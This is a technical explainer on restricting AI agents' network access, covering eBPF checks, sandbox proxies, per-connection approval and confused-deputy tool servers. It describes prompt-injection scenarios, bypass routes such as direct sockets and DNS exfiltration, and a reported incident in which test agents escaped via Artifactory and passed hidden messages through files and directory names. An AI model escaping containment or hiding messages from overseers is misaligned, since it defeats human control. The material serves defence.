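ProcRoute checks only processes below the group its program is attached to. If agent C is allowed to use Docker, it can ask the Docker service to start a container, and that container's group may be outside that part of the tree. The company should attach the program at the root of the tree or prevent the agents from using any service that starts processes for them.

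A child process inherits its parent's group, so a tool that B starts has B's permissions even if it is a different program. ProcRoute has an optional check that cancels a process's earlier verification in the kernel each time the process starts a new executable. A background service then computes the file's SHA-256 digest and compares it with the one on record, and ProcRoute refuses internal connections until they match. A child that keeps running its parent's code without starting a new executable keeps its rights.

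This check suits a browser better than an agent, because an agent starts compilers, package managers and database clients, each with its own digest. If B's principal required the digest of Node.js, the harness could reach the payroll database but the database client it launches could not. The check works if the harness makes the connection itself, but it has the same weakness as SPIRE's digest selector.

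ProcRoute also lets other programs add restrictions further down the tree. Suppose one eBPF program covers group G and another covers group H, which lies inside G. The kernel runs both for a process in H and allows the connection only if both agree:

allowed in H = allowed by G's program ∩ allowed by H's program

A set can't grow when you intersect it with another, so H's program can remove permissions but never add any, and the same is true at any depth of nesting. Agent B's launcher could put a sub-agent into a child group that permits only the model API, and a mistake in that inner rule could never give the sub-agent more access than B has. Three nested groups with one program each can also enforce the formula from the section on separating agents, in which an instance gets only what its owner, its software and its task all allow.

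The guarantee requires an attachment setting that lets programs run alongside one another instead of replacing one another. It also assumes that the programs only allow or refuse connections, because an inner program that rewrites the destination could send an approved connection somewhere else.

### What the tests measured

Sagayam tested ProcRoute on a single machine, where all traffic stayed local, and on two machines joined by WireGuard, a common VPN protocol.

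| Test | Set-up | ProcRoute | nftables with control-group rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to connect | Two machines | 93 µs, 3.6 µs above the tunnel alone | 97 µs |
| Throughput of one connection | Two machines | 8,878 Mbit/s, same as the tunnel alone | 7,836 Mbit/s |
| Median time to connect | One machine | 25.6 µs, 2.7 µs above no check | 30.3 µs |
| Unauthorised attempts refused | One machine | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 |
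| Attempts let through during reload | One machine | 0 of 1,240,367 | 3,085 of 3,485 |

The 93 µs comes from a version that splits the work. The laptop only labels the traffic with its principal, and a gateway at the far end of the tunnel blocks what the policy doesn't allow. The local check adds the 2.7 µs measured on the single machine. Both delays are tiny compared with a call to a language model, which takes seconds. The lookup didn't slow down noticeably between 4 and 4,096 address blocks, or between 5 and 200 principals. Local throughput was 9% lower with ProcRoute, which is surprising because the program runs once per connection, not once per packet.

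The 82 attempts covered remote login, web, remote desktop, database and DNS services on internal addresses, and a process without a principal made all of them. That matches the phishing attachment but doesn't test the most important case with several agents, where agent A has a grant for the code server and tries to reach the payroll database. Step 5 of the decision function would refuse A, but a company that builds such a system should include this attempt in its own tests. Since nftables also refused all 82 attempts, the result doesn't show that ProcRoute blocks more.

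In the reload test, an unauthorised process tried to connect in a tight loop while the controller replaced the policy ten times. ProcRoute stays safe by updating its tables in a fixed order. In tables where a missing entry means the connection is refused, it deletes old entries before adding new ones. In the internal set, a missing entry means the address is external and therefore open, so ProcRoute adds new entries before deleting old ones. During the update, a process can reach only what the old or the new policy allows.

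nftables did badly in that test because Sagayam emptied the rules with one command and loaded the new ones with another. Netfilter warns that after such a flush the kernel accepts any valid packet. nftables can also apply a whole file as a single step, so an administrator who puts the flush and the new rules into the same file avoids the gap. The test is a good reason to check how a company's scripts reload its firewall, but it doesn't show that ProcRoute is inherently safer.

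### Withdrawing a permission

A check inside connect() has no effect on connections that are already open. If the company withdraws B's access to the payroll database, ProcRoute refuses B's new connections to it as soon as the tables change, but B could keep reading through one that is already open.

ProcRoute numbers its policies and marks each socket with the number of the policy that allowed it. Every policy change raises the current number. When a process sends a UDP message through a socket with an old number, the kernel refuses it, which took about 27 µs in the tests. For TCP, a background program looks for old connections once a second and closes them. It closed 50 in about 11 ms, but a connection opened just before the change could stay open for up to a second. At the 8,878 Mbit/s that Sagayam measured, a process could copy about 1.1 GB in that time, probably more than the salary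 table of a medium-sized company.

The numbering is also coarse, because a change for one principal makes the UDP sockets of all principals old. Withdrawing a right from agent C could therefore briefly interrupt the UDP traffic of A and B. Sagayam proposes a separate number for each principal, along with a kernel hook that checks established TCP connections as they send.

nftables avoids the delay by testing every packet. If the administrator deletes the line that allows account 2002 to reach the payroll database, B's open connections stop at the next packet. Many administrators add a common line that accepts all packets of established connections, which would bring the delay back and could let old connections continue indefinitely.

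### What ProcRoute can't stop

Code that runs inside an authorised process has all of that process's rights. If an attacker exploits a memory error in a browser, or a user installs a malicious extension, ProcRoute can't distinguish the injected code from the browser's own. Sagayam acknowledges this and excludes such attacks from the design, because any system that controls access per process has the same limit.

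The limit is more serious for AI agents than for browsers, because a malicious document can trick agent B into misusing its permissions without any memory error. ProcRoute would keep agent C out of the payroll database but wouldn't stop a misled B from reading every salary in it. Agents in the same process also share a principal.

ProcRoute also assumes that the attacker isn't root, since root could remove the program or change its tables. ProcRoute decides by address, not by name. Each principal can have only one port rule per address. If B needed the payroll database on port 5432 and a status page on port 443 of the same machine, the controller would reject the two rules as ambiguous. According to the paper, audits suggest that 15–25% of rule sets in company firewalls contain comparable overlaps. Sagayam outlines an extra lookup, taking about 40 nanoseconds, that would remove the restriction.

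### ActPlane: rules that follow the data

None of the rules so far depend on what a process has done before. Agent B may connect to the model API whether or not it has just read a salary file. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, made for AI agents, whose rules can take this history into account.

ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. An administrator declares a source, such as a .env file, where developers often keep passwords. A process that reads the file receives its label, as does any file that process writes and any process that then reads the written file. If a rule forbids the label on outgoing connections, the kernel refuses the labeled process's next connect() call. This works even if the agent writes a script to read the file and runs it later, because the kernel also tracks the script's process.

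Such a rule could help with a general assistant that needs both the web and the payroll database. The administrator could let it browse until it receives payroll data and block its web connections from then on. The account and control-group rules can't express this, since they either allow the web or don't. However, the label covers the whole process, so a harness that reads a single salary would keep the label for as long as it runs and could no longer reach the web, even for an unrelated question.

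In ActPlane, as in ProcRoute, an inner level can tighten the rules but not loosen them. ActPlane ties a policy domain to each process and its descendants, and a child domain inherits its parent's rules and can add its own. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts. It can add rules for itself and its sub-agents, but the kernel rejects any that would weaken an inherited rule. If an attacker controls the agent completely, only the rules the agent added are at risk.

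A rule can notify the agent, block the operation, or kill the process. ActPlane kills a process only after the operation has happened, so a rule to keep salary data off the web should block the operation instead. ActPlane can also return the reason for a refusal, for example that the agent must run the tests before committing code.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 190 recorded situations from coding work, based on 38 rules from public software projects. A situation counted as correct if the agent broke the rule and then corrected itself after ActPlane stepped in, or if the agent followed the rule and ActPlane left it alone. A language model judged the outcomes. ActPlane got 75.8% right, against 45.3–48.9% for three systems that check the agent's tool requests. ActPlane did best where the forbidden action was hidden inside a script. Without the explanations, the same kernel checks scored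 only 53.7%, mostly because agents often didn't change course after a bare refusal. ActPlane also stepped in wrongly in 18 of the 76 situations where the agent followed the rule.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent did so in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), using rules that another model had written from the task descriptions alone. Some of the other 28 involved harmful text, which is outside ActPlane's scope. In others, the agent did the damage inside a separate service, for example by uploading a file or changing a database record, and ActPlane doesn't track what happens there. ActPlane could therefore block agent B's connection to the payroll database but couldn't judge what B does with the data once connected.

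The overhead was low. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of 68 agent actions took 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the build took up to 8.4% longer. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time needed to refuse an action and explain why.

Most of the evidence concerns commands and files. When a model turned 607 rules from the software projects into ActPlane's language, about 60% of the checks covered running programs, 37% covered writing files, and less than 1% covered network operations. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for ActPlane's general approach than for its network rules. A company that wants to use those rules to keep salary data off the web would have to test them on its own agents first.

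## Sending each agent through a proxy or an approval step

The account rules on the example host can distinguish between agents, but not between sites that share an address. They also can't let agent A read projects on the code server while stopping it from deleting them. An egress proxy, a program that all outgoing connections must pass through, can do both because it inspects more of the traffic.

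To reach an HTTPS site through a proxy, a client first sends a CONNECT request that names the destination, for example code.company.example on port 443. The proxy checks the name against the agent's list, looks up the address, opens a connection and relays the encrypted data. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can read each request's method (such as GET for reading or DELETE for removing), path and content. It can also add a password or key to the request, so the agent doesn't need to hold one.

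A proxy can also close the DNS gap in the account rules if it checks each name before looking it up. The agents no longer look up names themselves, so the company can delete the line that lets them use the host's DNS service.

### Making the proxy the only way out

Administrators often configure a proxy through an environment variable such as HTTP_PROXY, but a program can ignore it. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, tested this on a small Kubernetes cluster, using an agent whose pod was configured with a proxy that refused every request. The agent first posted data to a forbidden service with an ordinary HTTP client, which used the proxy setting, and the proxy blocked the request. It then opened a socket directly to the same service, and the data arrived. This can happen without an attacker, because some download tools don't read the setting.

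The kernel has to block every other route. On the example host, the company could run the proxy under its own account, give it one port per agent, and replace the earlier rules with these:

```
meta skuid 2001 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 8001 accept
meta skuid 2002 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 8002 accept
meta skuid 2002 ip daddr 198.51.100.20 tcp dport 5432 accept
meta skuid 2003 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 8003 accept
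meta skuid { 2001, 2002, 2003 } reject
ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 8001-8003 reject
```

Agent B keeps its direct connection to the payroll database, which doesn't use HTTP. A program that ignores the proxy setting now gets an error instead of a connection. The port also identifies the agent, because only account 2002 can connect to port 8002. The proxy can therefore apply B's list to everything that arrives there without trusting any name in the request. The last line blocks the host's other programs from these ports.

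### How OpenShell checks a connection

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, environments with limited access to files, processes and the network. NVIDIA (2026) announced in September that OpenShell would be part of its Open Agent Safety Platform, after several AI companies reported that agents had escaped from test environments. NVIDIA argues that agents need security controls independent of them, just as browsers isolate web pages instead of trusting their code.

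Each sandbox has a supervisor, a trusted program that contains the proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a sandbox can't reach anything by default. The supervisor refuses a connection unless a policy entry matches the destination's name, its port and the executable making the call.

The proxy then looks up the destination's address and refuses internal addresses that the policy doesn't declare, so an attacker can't reach an internal machine by pointing an outside name at it. It blocks some addresses even if the policy allows them, including the one where cloud machines can fetch their own credentials. By default, the proxy also decrypts TLS connections and compares the site named in each HTTP request with the destination it approved. Without this check, an agent could name the model API in its CONNECT request and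 then request another site on the same shared server.

OpenShell's rule about executables can match either the program that opened the connection or one of its ancestors (the program that started it, the one that started that, and so on). OpenShell computes a SHA-256 digest the first time it observes an executable at an authorised path, and refuses connections if the digest later changes. This takes less work than ProcRoute's check, where the administrator has to record the right digest in advance. But if someone had already tampered with the file, OpenShell would record the tampered version's digest and accept it. The system directories are read-only by default, which reduces this risk while the sandbox runs.

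An entry for agent A might look like this, assuming the company's code server has the same interface as GitHub. The format comes from NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*.

```
network_policies:
  code_server:
    endpoints:
      - host: code.company.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-write
        deny_rules:
          - method: PUT
            path: "/repos/*/branches/*/protection"
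    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

The "read-write" setting allows the HTTP methods for reading, creating and changing things, but not DELETE. The deny rule also stops A from changing the settings that protect important branches. Git opens its HTTPS connections through a helper program, which the entry doesn't need to list because git is the helper's ancestor process.

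Two of these lines are easy to forget. Without "protocol: rest", the proxy applies no request rules, so it allows any method and path. Without "enforcement: enforce", it logs requests that break the rules but forwards them anyway. NVIDIA's full example sets enforcement for GitHub but not for npm, the JavaScript package registry, although the npm entry is supposed to be read-only. Under the current default, an agent with a publishing key could upload a package there, and a malicious web page could supply the key. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to learn what the agent needs, so the company running the agent has to remember to switch to enforcement afterward.

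OpenShell restricts the sandbox's network access instead of relying on proxy settings. With Docker and Podman, another container program, the sandbox has no network and communicates with its supervisor through a private socket. Virtual machines have no network device. In Kubernetes, a network policy permits only the channel to the supervisor, but as with the earlier problem, this works only if the network plugin enforces such policies. Gopalakrishna describes OpenShell as acting on traffic that uses the proxy. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, the sandbox has no other route out, but an administrator on Kubernetes should test this by trying to open a direct connection from inside a sandbox.

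### An executable is not an agent

If agents A, B and C run in one sandbox and all three harnesses are Node.js processes, the executable condition can't tell them apart, for the same reason that SPIRE's digest selector can't. Agent C's entry for the public web has to list Node.js, so A and B can reach the web too. The company would have a more precise policy language but the same excess pairs.

Listing more specific programs doesn't solve this, because any program in the sandbox can run them. If only git may reach the code server, a malicious installation script in one of A's packages could still run git, and its traffic would match the rule. Broader entries are worse. If the entry lists Node.js, the ancestor rule extends access to every program that the harness starts. This avoids the problem that ProcRoute's digest check has with agents' tools, but it also lets any tool B starts reach the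 database.

The company therefore needs one sandbox per agent, each with its own policy, and two sandboxes if two copies of agent B need different permissions. The sandbox then identifies which agent is calling, and the executable condition limits which of that agent's tools may use a destination. This condition helps against accidents and simple attacks, such as a script that tries to send data to the code server with its own code. Sub-agents inside one harness still share everything.

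### Keys that the agent never holds

Agents usually keep their API keys in environment variables or files, and instructions in a malicious document can lead them to reveal the keys. OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead. When a request leaves the sandbox, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only for the hosts, ports and paths listed for that key. If B posts all its environment variables to an unlisted website, the website receives the placeholder instead of the key.

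Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar feature for the sandboxes that Cloudflare rents out. Customers write a short program, called an outbound Worker, that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine and handles each HTTP request the sandbox sends. The program can add a key to requests for one host and choose the key by the sandbox's ID, so two agents can use the same service with different rights. Cloudflare points out that many services don't accept identity tokens, and a proxy can also work with services that accept only a fixed key.

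Neither feature restricts what the agent can do with the key through the proxy. If the key allows payments, a misled agent can make them. The company can also lose data if the agent supplies its own key. Suppose a malicious document tells B to send the salary records to the model API with the attacker's key. The destination is on B's list, but the records end up in the attacker's account. The proxy can prevent this by replacing or rejecting any key the agent supplies.

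### Approving a new destination

No list of allowed destinations covers everything an agent will need, especially a general assistant. When an agent in OpenShell tries to reach a destination that isn't on its list, the supervisor refuses and shows the request to an operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the destination to the sandbox's policy, a change that NVIDIA warns lasts until someone deletes the sandbox. Another feature, off by default, lets the agent draft the new rule itself. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the structured rule as what the developer approves and the agent's explanation as background. This is the right approach, because a misled agent may write a convincing explanation for a harmful rule.

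Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA has also tested an AI system as the reviewer. Challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. The AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which was malformed and contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

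The 416 decisions came in 9 hours of sessions, or about one every 78 seconds. A person reviewing at that pace would soon approve proposals without reading them, which is a reason to automate the review. The reviewer made one mistake in 416 decisions, a low rate given that the agents were trying to cause one. At the same rate, though, a company that handled 1,000 such proposals a day would approve two or three bad ones. In this test, the later check prevented harm, but the bad proposal was malformed, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if the reviewer approved a well-formed one by mistake.

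A fixed check on the policy is less open to persuasion than a reviewer. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) discusses applying formal methods, which prove statements mathematically, to permission changes for long-running agents. Such a check would look for any request that the new policy allows and that writes to the protected repository. If a solver proves that there is none, the result covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. The proof applies only to the written policy, so it doesn't help if the service changes data in response to a request that looks like a read.

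### Holding each connection for a verdict

Approving a destination also approves every later connection to it. If an operator lets agent B download a tax form from a file-sharing site, a malicious document could have B upload salary records to the same site an hour later. According to Gopalakrishna, Claude Code's sandbox similarly asks the user about a new host and then allows that host for the rest of the session. Gopalakrishna proposes connection escrow instead, where each approval covers a single connection.

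In the tests, each agent had its own control group, and on Kubernetes that was the pod's group. A connection goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls connect(). An eBPF program of 98 instructions, attached to the control group, records the destination, the process ID, the group and the socket's cookie, a number that the kernel assigns to identify the socket. It then rewrites the destination so that the socket connects to a local program, the interceptor. To the agent, the call seems to have succeeded.
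2. The interceptor uses the cookie to find the record. It adds the path and digest of the executable, and the identity of the pod, including its SPIFFE name.
3. It reads the first data the agent sends, up to 4 KiB and for at most 150 milliseconds. An unencrypted HTTP request contains the method, host and path, and the start of a TLS connection normally contains the server's name.
4. It sends all this to the verifier, a separate program with its own signing key, which applies the rules for that SPIFFE name.
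5. The verifier returns a signed verdict. It names the cookie, includes a hash of the destination and the first data, and expires after a set time.
6. The interceptor checks the signature and all of these details, and checks that nobody has used the verdict before. Only then does it connect to the destination and forward the data. In every other case it resets the agent's connection.

The host sends no packets to a refused destination, not even the one that would open the connection. Agent C can't use a stolen verdict because C's socket has a different cookie. The agents also can't request their own approvals, because a connection to the verifier's address goes through the same steps and the verifier always refuses it.

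A rule can also put a connection on hold until an operator decides. The interceptor has its own deadline, one second in the tests, and resets the connection if no verdict arrives in time. It rejects late approvals, so an operator can't accidentally open a connection the agent attempted earlier. One second is enough for an automatic check but not for a person. The company could set a longer deadline, but many programs give up after a few seconds without a response. OpenShell avoids this by refusing the connection immediately and letting the agent try again after approval, but this requires a standing permission.

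The prototype passed all 36 of its adversarial checks, which included forged, expired and reused verdicts, a verdict for another socket, a stopped verifier, a renamed program and connections from child processes. A simpler version that uses iptables to match user accounts passed the 33 checks that apply to it. These are the author's own tests, so they show that the prototype behaves as designed, but not whether it resists attacks the author didn't think of.

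The median hold was 4.3 milliseconds for one connection at a time on a single machine. Opening a connection and getting a reply took 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.7 without the system. The decision took 24 microseconds, and the exchange with the verifier took about half of the hold. With 16 agents connecting at once on two processor cores, the median hold rose to 32 milliseconds. On a Kubernetes cluster, six pods each opened 100 connections to a permitted service, and the system held and released all 600, with a median hold of 18 milliseconds. These delays won't noticeably slow an agent that waits seconds for its model, but they might slow a package manager that opens hundreds of connections.

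Those 600 connections were all legitimate, so the run shows that the system kept up with the load and that no connection bypassed the interceptor. It doesn't show how the system handles many permitted and forbidden connections arriving together.

The system has several other limits:

- It comes from one independent researcher, and the prototype has run only on a single node.
- It covers IPv4 only. On the example host, the company would have to block IPv6 for the agents with a separate rule, or they could go around it.
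- It doesn't hold UDP. The kernel program permits queries to the cluster's DNS server and refuses all other UDP, so an agent can still hide data in the names it looks up.
- After release, the interceptor relays the rest of the connection without checking it.
- It trusts the node, as ProcRoute does, so it can't stop an attacker with root access.

For untrusted hosts, NVIDIA offers Sentry, an optional part of its platform that runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, in the machine's network path. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. An attacker who controlled the host's kernel would not automatically control Sentry, but Sentry would still need reliable evidence of which agent sent the traffic, and some of that evidence comes from the host.

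### Outbound rules in hosted services

A company that rents its agents' environment from a cloud provider can leave much of this work to the provider. Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for building and running agents, introduced outbound policies for individual agents in September 2026. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes an invoice agent that needs a finance service and a vendor service. Its policy allows the two host names and denies everything else. The policy is part of the agent's definition, not its code, so a new software library inside the agent can't bypass it.

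The example policy starts in audit mode, in which Foundry records the agent's calls but doesn't block them until someone changes the network mode to "Enforced". A reviewer could easily miss this because the file already contains the words "Deny" and "Blocking". Even in enforced mode, Foundry separately allows the connections its own platform needs. Imam recommends testing one permitted and one forbidden destination. Microsoft doesn't intend the feature for production use yet.

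Cloudflare's outbound Workers are more flexible because the rule is a program. One of Cloudflare's examples refuses and logs every request other than GET. The rules can also change while the sandbox runs, so a sandbox can download its packages from npm and GitHub and then lose access to both. This would suit agent A, whose installation scripts are most likely to cause trouble in the first few minutes. But a reviewer has to read code to find out what an agent may reach, whereas Foundry's list of names takes a few seconds to check. Cloudflare's examples deal with HTTP requests, so a customer should test what happens to other traffic.

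| | OpenShell | Connection escrow | Foundry | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy covers | One sandbox | One workload identity | One agent definition | One type of sandbox, with exceptions by ID |
| What a rule can test | Name, port, executable, method, path | Name or address, port, and the first request if unencrypted | Host name | Anything in an HTTP request |
| How long an approval lasts | Until someone deletes the sandbox | One connection | Until someone changes the policy | Until the program changes the rule |
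| State in late 2026 | Version 0.1.0, open source | Research prototype | Preview | In use since April |

For agents on the company's own host, OpenShell with one sandbox per agent is the most practical of these options. It is the only one that combines an enforced route, request rules and credential handling in software the company can run itself. Connection escrow has a better approach to approvals but isn't ready for production.

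### Reaching the bank and paying the right person

A sceptic can object that all of this controls the wrong thing. The copy of agent B that makes payments has to reach the bank, and once it can, a destination rule has nothing more to contribute. It allows a salary payment to an employee and a transfer of the whole payroll to a criminal equally. Finer rules help, but only up to a point:

| Rule | What it still allows |
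|---|---|
| The bank's address, port 443 | Anything on any site at that address |
| The bank's host name | Any operation at the bank |
| Only POST requests to /payments | A payment of any amount to anyone |
| The same, with recipient and amount checked against the approved payroll | A wrong payment that is on the approved list |

OpenShell's rules for ordinary web services reach the third row. They can test the method, path and query parameters, but the recipient and amount are normally in the request body. NVIDIA recommends these rules for services "where intent is encoded in method and path". For GraphQL, a query language in which the operation is part of the body, OpenShell can read the operation's type, name and top-level fields. It can therefore forbid "deleteRepository" outright, but its rules can't test which repository or how much money is involved. Cloudflare's programs could reach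 the fourth row, because they receive the whole request and can compare it with a list. The company would then have to maintain a small payments checker inside its network proxy and update it whenever the bank changes its format.

The fourth row is better handled by a service that the company owns. Suppose a person approves the November payroll and a small payroll service stores it. Agent B can then send only one request, such as `POST /payroll-runs/2026-11/release`, and the service pays exactly the people on the stored list. The agent no longer chooses recipients or amounts, so a rule on method and path covers everything it can decide. Only the payroll service holds the bank's key, and B's network policy doesn't include the bank. This takes more work than writing a rule, but it suits any action where a mistake would be serious.

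Request rules also protect data less well than they protect systems. A read-only rule stops an agent from changing a website, but not from sending data to it, because the agent can put a salary in the address of the page it requests. If an attacker owns the site, the salary appears in the site's logs. Limiting agent C to GET requests on the public web is therefore a sensible way to protect other people's websites, but the company's own data is safe from C mainly because C can't reach it. Because agent B can read salaries, restricting which destinations it can contact matters more than restricting which request methods it can use.

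Path rules can limit an agent to part of a site that hosts many customers. If agent A uses a public code-hosting service, a rule that allows only the company's own projects stops it from pushing code to an attacker's project on the same site, which a host-name rule can't do.

### What decrypting the traffic costs

HTTPS encrypts a request's method and path, so the proxy has to pose as the destination and decrypt the connection to apply request rules. For each sandbox, OpenShell creates a certificate authority, a key that can sign certificates for any website, and configures the programs inside to trust it. The proxy decrypts the agent's request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real service.

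The proxy then handles salaries, prompts and keys unencrypted, which makes it the most attractive program on the host to attack. Giving each sandbox its own certificate authority limits the damage, because an attacker who steals a signing key can deceive only the programs in that sandbox. A single company-wide authority would put all agents at risk. The agent also stops checking the real service's certificate, so the proxy must check it carefully.

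Some programs stop working behind a decrypting proxy because they don't trust its certificate authority. OpenShell sets six environment variables so that common tools, including Node.js, curl and git, trust its authority, but programs that keep their own list of authorities reject the connection until someone configures them. Client certificates are a harder problem, because a service reached through the proxy doesn't receive the certificate that SPIRE issued to B. OpenShell can pass such connections through without decrypting them, which lets the service verify B, but OpenShell then can't read the requests, apply rules to them or insert keys.

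Gopalakrishna tries to avoid this choice by reading the data before the agent encrypts it. An eBPF program attached to the agent's TLS library copies the outgoing data, and a classifier scores it while the interceptor holds back the encrypted version. The interceptor never has a key, and the agent still checks the real server's certificate. In tests, agents in three programming environments sent a harmless request and then, over the same connection, a second one containing a made-up secret. A version that checked every write blocked the secret every time, but one that checked only the first piece of data never did.

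The method works against malicious documents but not malicious code. If an agent runs an attacker's program, the program could send a harmless decoy through the library and the real data another way. The prototype also copies at most 16 KiB of each write, so it could miss salary records further into a long request. Its classifier is a placeholder, and the tests ran on one machine with an older version of TLS. The method is promising for companies that can't accept a decrypting proxy, but it isn't ready to be one of their main controls.

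A simpler way to insert keys, which needs no false certificate, is to change the model API's address in the harness's settings. Many harnesses allow this. The company can point B's harness to an unencrypted port on the same host, where the proxy adds the key and opens an encrypted connection to the provider. The request travels unencrypted only within the host. This works only for software with such a setting, but the model API is the one destination that all three agents share.

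The company can decide for each destination whether to decrypt traffic. On the example host, decrypting A's traffic to the code server is worthwhile because the path shows which project A is changing. The payroll database should check B's certificate itself, so the proxy should not decrypt that connection. For C's web traffic, decryption would mainly let the proxy restrict C to GET requests and keep detailed logs, but it would expose everything C reads and sends. Blocking a list of host names and capping the volume of outgoing data would be simpler, though neither would stop a patient attacker.

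## Keeping the agent's identity when a shared program makes the connection

Every control on the example host so far identifies an agent by the account, control group or permitted proxy port of its own processes. This fails when the agent asks another program to connect for it. Suppose agents A and C share a tool server that runs under its own account, user ID 2010. It can change projects on the code server, as A needs, and fetch web pages, as C needs. The kernel attributes all these connections to account 2010, whichever agent asked for them.

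The account rules don't restrict this tool server, because their last line rejects traffic only from accounts 2001, 2002 and 2003. The company has to add the account of every such service to the rules and allow it every destination that any of its callers needs. For A and C, those destinations are the code server and the web, so each agent can reach one destination it doesn't need. Like the address 192.0.2.10, the tool server's account is shared by several agents, so a rule based on it can't treat them differently.

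### The confused deputy on the host

Suppose C reads a malicious web page with instructions to change a project on the code server. C's account can't connect there, but C can ask the tool server, which connects with its own rights and the key it holds for A. The network rule allows the connection, and the code server accepts the key because it is valid. The tool server is a confused deputy, a program that uses its rights on behalf of a caller who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that could write to the directory where a company kept its billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

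A larger case occurred at OpenAI, whose technical report covers agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026. The agents were supposed to install software through Artifactory, an internal package service, instead of using the internet directly. In May, some of them found a flaw that let them reach the internet by making Artifactory request other addresses for them. OpenAI had also given many agents the same Artifactory credential, which they used to leave each other messages in files. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. Within days, agents had found another flaw that gave them internet access and were exchanging messages again, this time in the names of directories. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which agent wrote which message, but they would not have fixed the flaws in Artifactory.

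If A signs in to the code server through a browser that C can also control, C can act with A's session. Process records can also name the wrong agent. On a Linux desktop, a command to open a page usually passes the address to a browser that is already running, so if A's harness started that browser, the kernel attributes C's page visits to A.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) checks tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol for this kind of fault. Some servers check nothing. Many obtain access once, store the credential and use it for every later request, whoever sends it. A smaller number tie access to the caller and ask for authorisation again when a new caller appears, and only these keep A and C apart. The team's software follows the code from the point where a request triggers an action to the sensitive operation, looking for an authorisation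 check along the way, and runs some servers to confirm the result.

Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorisation. The share was 52% among developer tools. In a separate review of 87 popular projects, 8 had authentication flaws that could let a remote attacker run commands on the server.

The 46.4% figure describes code, but the risk also depends on how someone installs it. If one harness starts a server as its own child process and nothing else can send it requests, a stored credential serves only one agent. The same code becomes dangerous once the server listens on the network. Huang and colleagues give a one-line command that connects a remote agent to any tool server it can reach.

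### One copy per agent, or a credential on every request

The simplest remedy is to run a copy of the tool server for each agent. If A's harness launches the server over standard input and output, the copy starts in A's account and control group, so the existing network rules apply to it. A's copy can reach the code server, but C's can't. Each copy needs its own key for the services it uses, because copies that read one shared key file would all have the same rights. Extra copies also use more memory, and copying defeats the purpose of some programs, such as a package cache, which saves downloads only if many agents share it.

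A tool server that the agents do share has to authenticate every request. If the agents connect through a local socket on the same host, the server can do this without any keys by getting the connecting account from the kernel, as SPIRE's node service does. If the server is on another machine, each agent can present a certificate or a token that names only that server. The server also needs its own list of which agent may use which tool, and it has to check the list on every call because the company may withdraw a right while a session is open.

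This moves the decision from the kernel into the tool server. The kernel still has to let account 2010 reach everything that either A or C needs, so a bug in the server's check would give C access to the code server. Running one copy of the server per agent is therefore the better default, and checking every request suits services that are impractical to copy.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, covers a related attack on tool servers that connect to outside services for their users. Suppose such a server is registered with a supplier under a single OAuth client ID, which it uses for all its agents. A payroll clerk approves access for agent B, and the supplier's site stores a cookie that records the approval. An attacker then registers a program with the tool server and sends the clerk a link. When the clerk opens it, the supplier's site finds the cookie and skips its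 consent page, and the attacker's program can gain access. To prevent this, the tool server has to ask the clerk to approve each program before it forwards a request to the supplier. It should also reject any return address that doesn't match the program's registration.

### When agents leave through one gateway

Between the host and the outside world, several common techniques merge the agents' traffic. The oldest is address translation. A gateway replaces the source address and port of each outgoing connection with its own and keeps a table so that it can deliver the replies. If A and B have private addresses, the table might look like this:

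| Agent's address and port | Address and port that the website receives |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.1, port 51514 | 192.0.2.10, port 40001 |
| 10.0.0.2, port 51514 | 192.0.2.10, port 40002 |

The website can't tell which agent is behind port 40001, and the company can tell only if it logs the translation table, because the gateway deletes an entry after the connection ends and may give the port to another agent. A complaint from outside has to include the port and the exact time, but many web servers record the address but not the port. According to a problem statement submitted to the IETF, an agent's identity also changes when it restarts behind a different translation entry or moves to another host.

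Gateways that handle whole requests make agents even harder to tell apart. Opening an encrypted connection takes time, so a gateway may keep a pool of open connections to the model API and send each request over whichever one is free. A's request can then follow B's on the same connection. HTTP/2, a widely used version of HTTP, also splits a connection into numbered streams, so requests from A, B and C can travel at the same time in interleaved pieces. A firewall between the gateway and the provider handles all this as one encrypted connection, so it can't block C without also blocking A and B. Each request has to carry its agent's identity, because a certificate authenticates the gateway for the whole connection.

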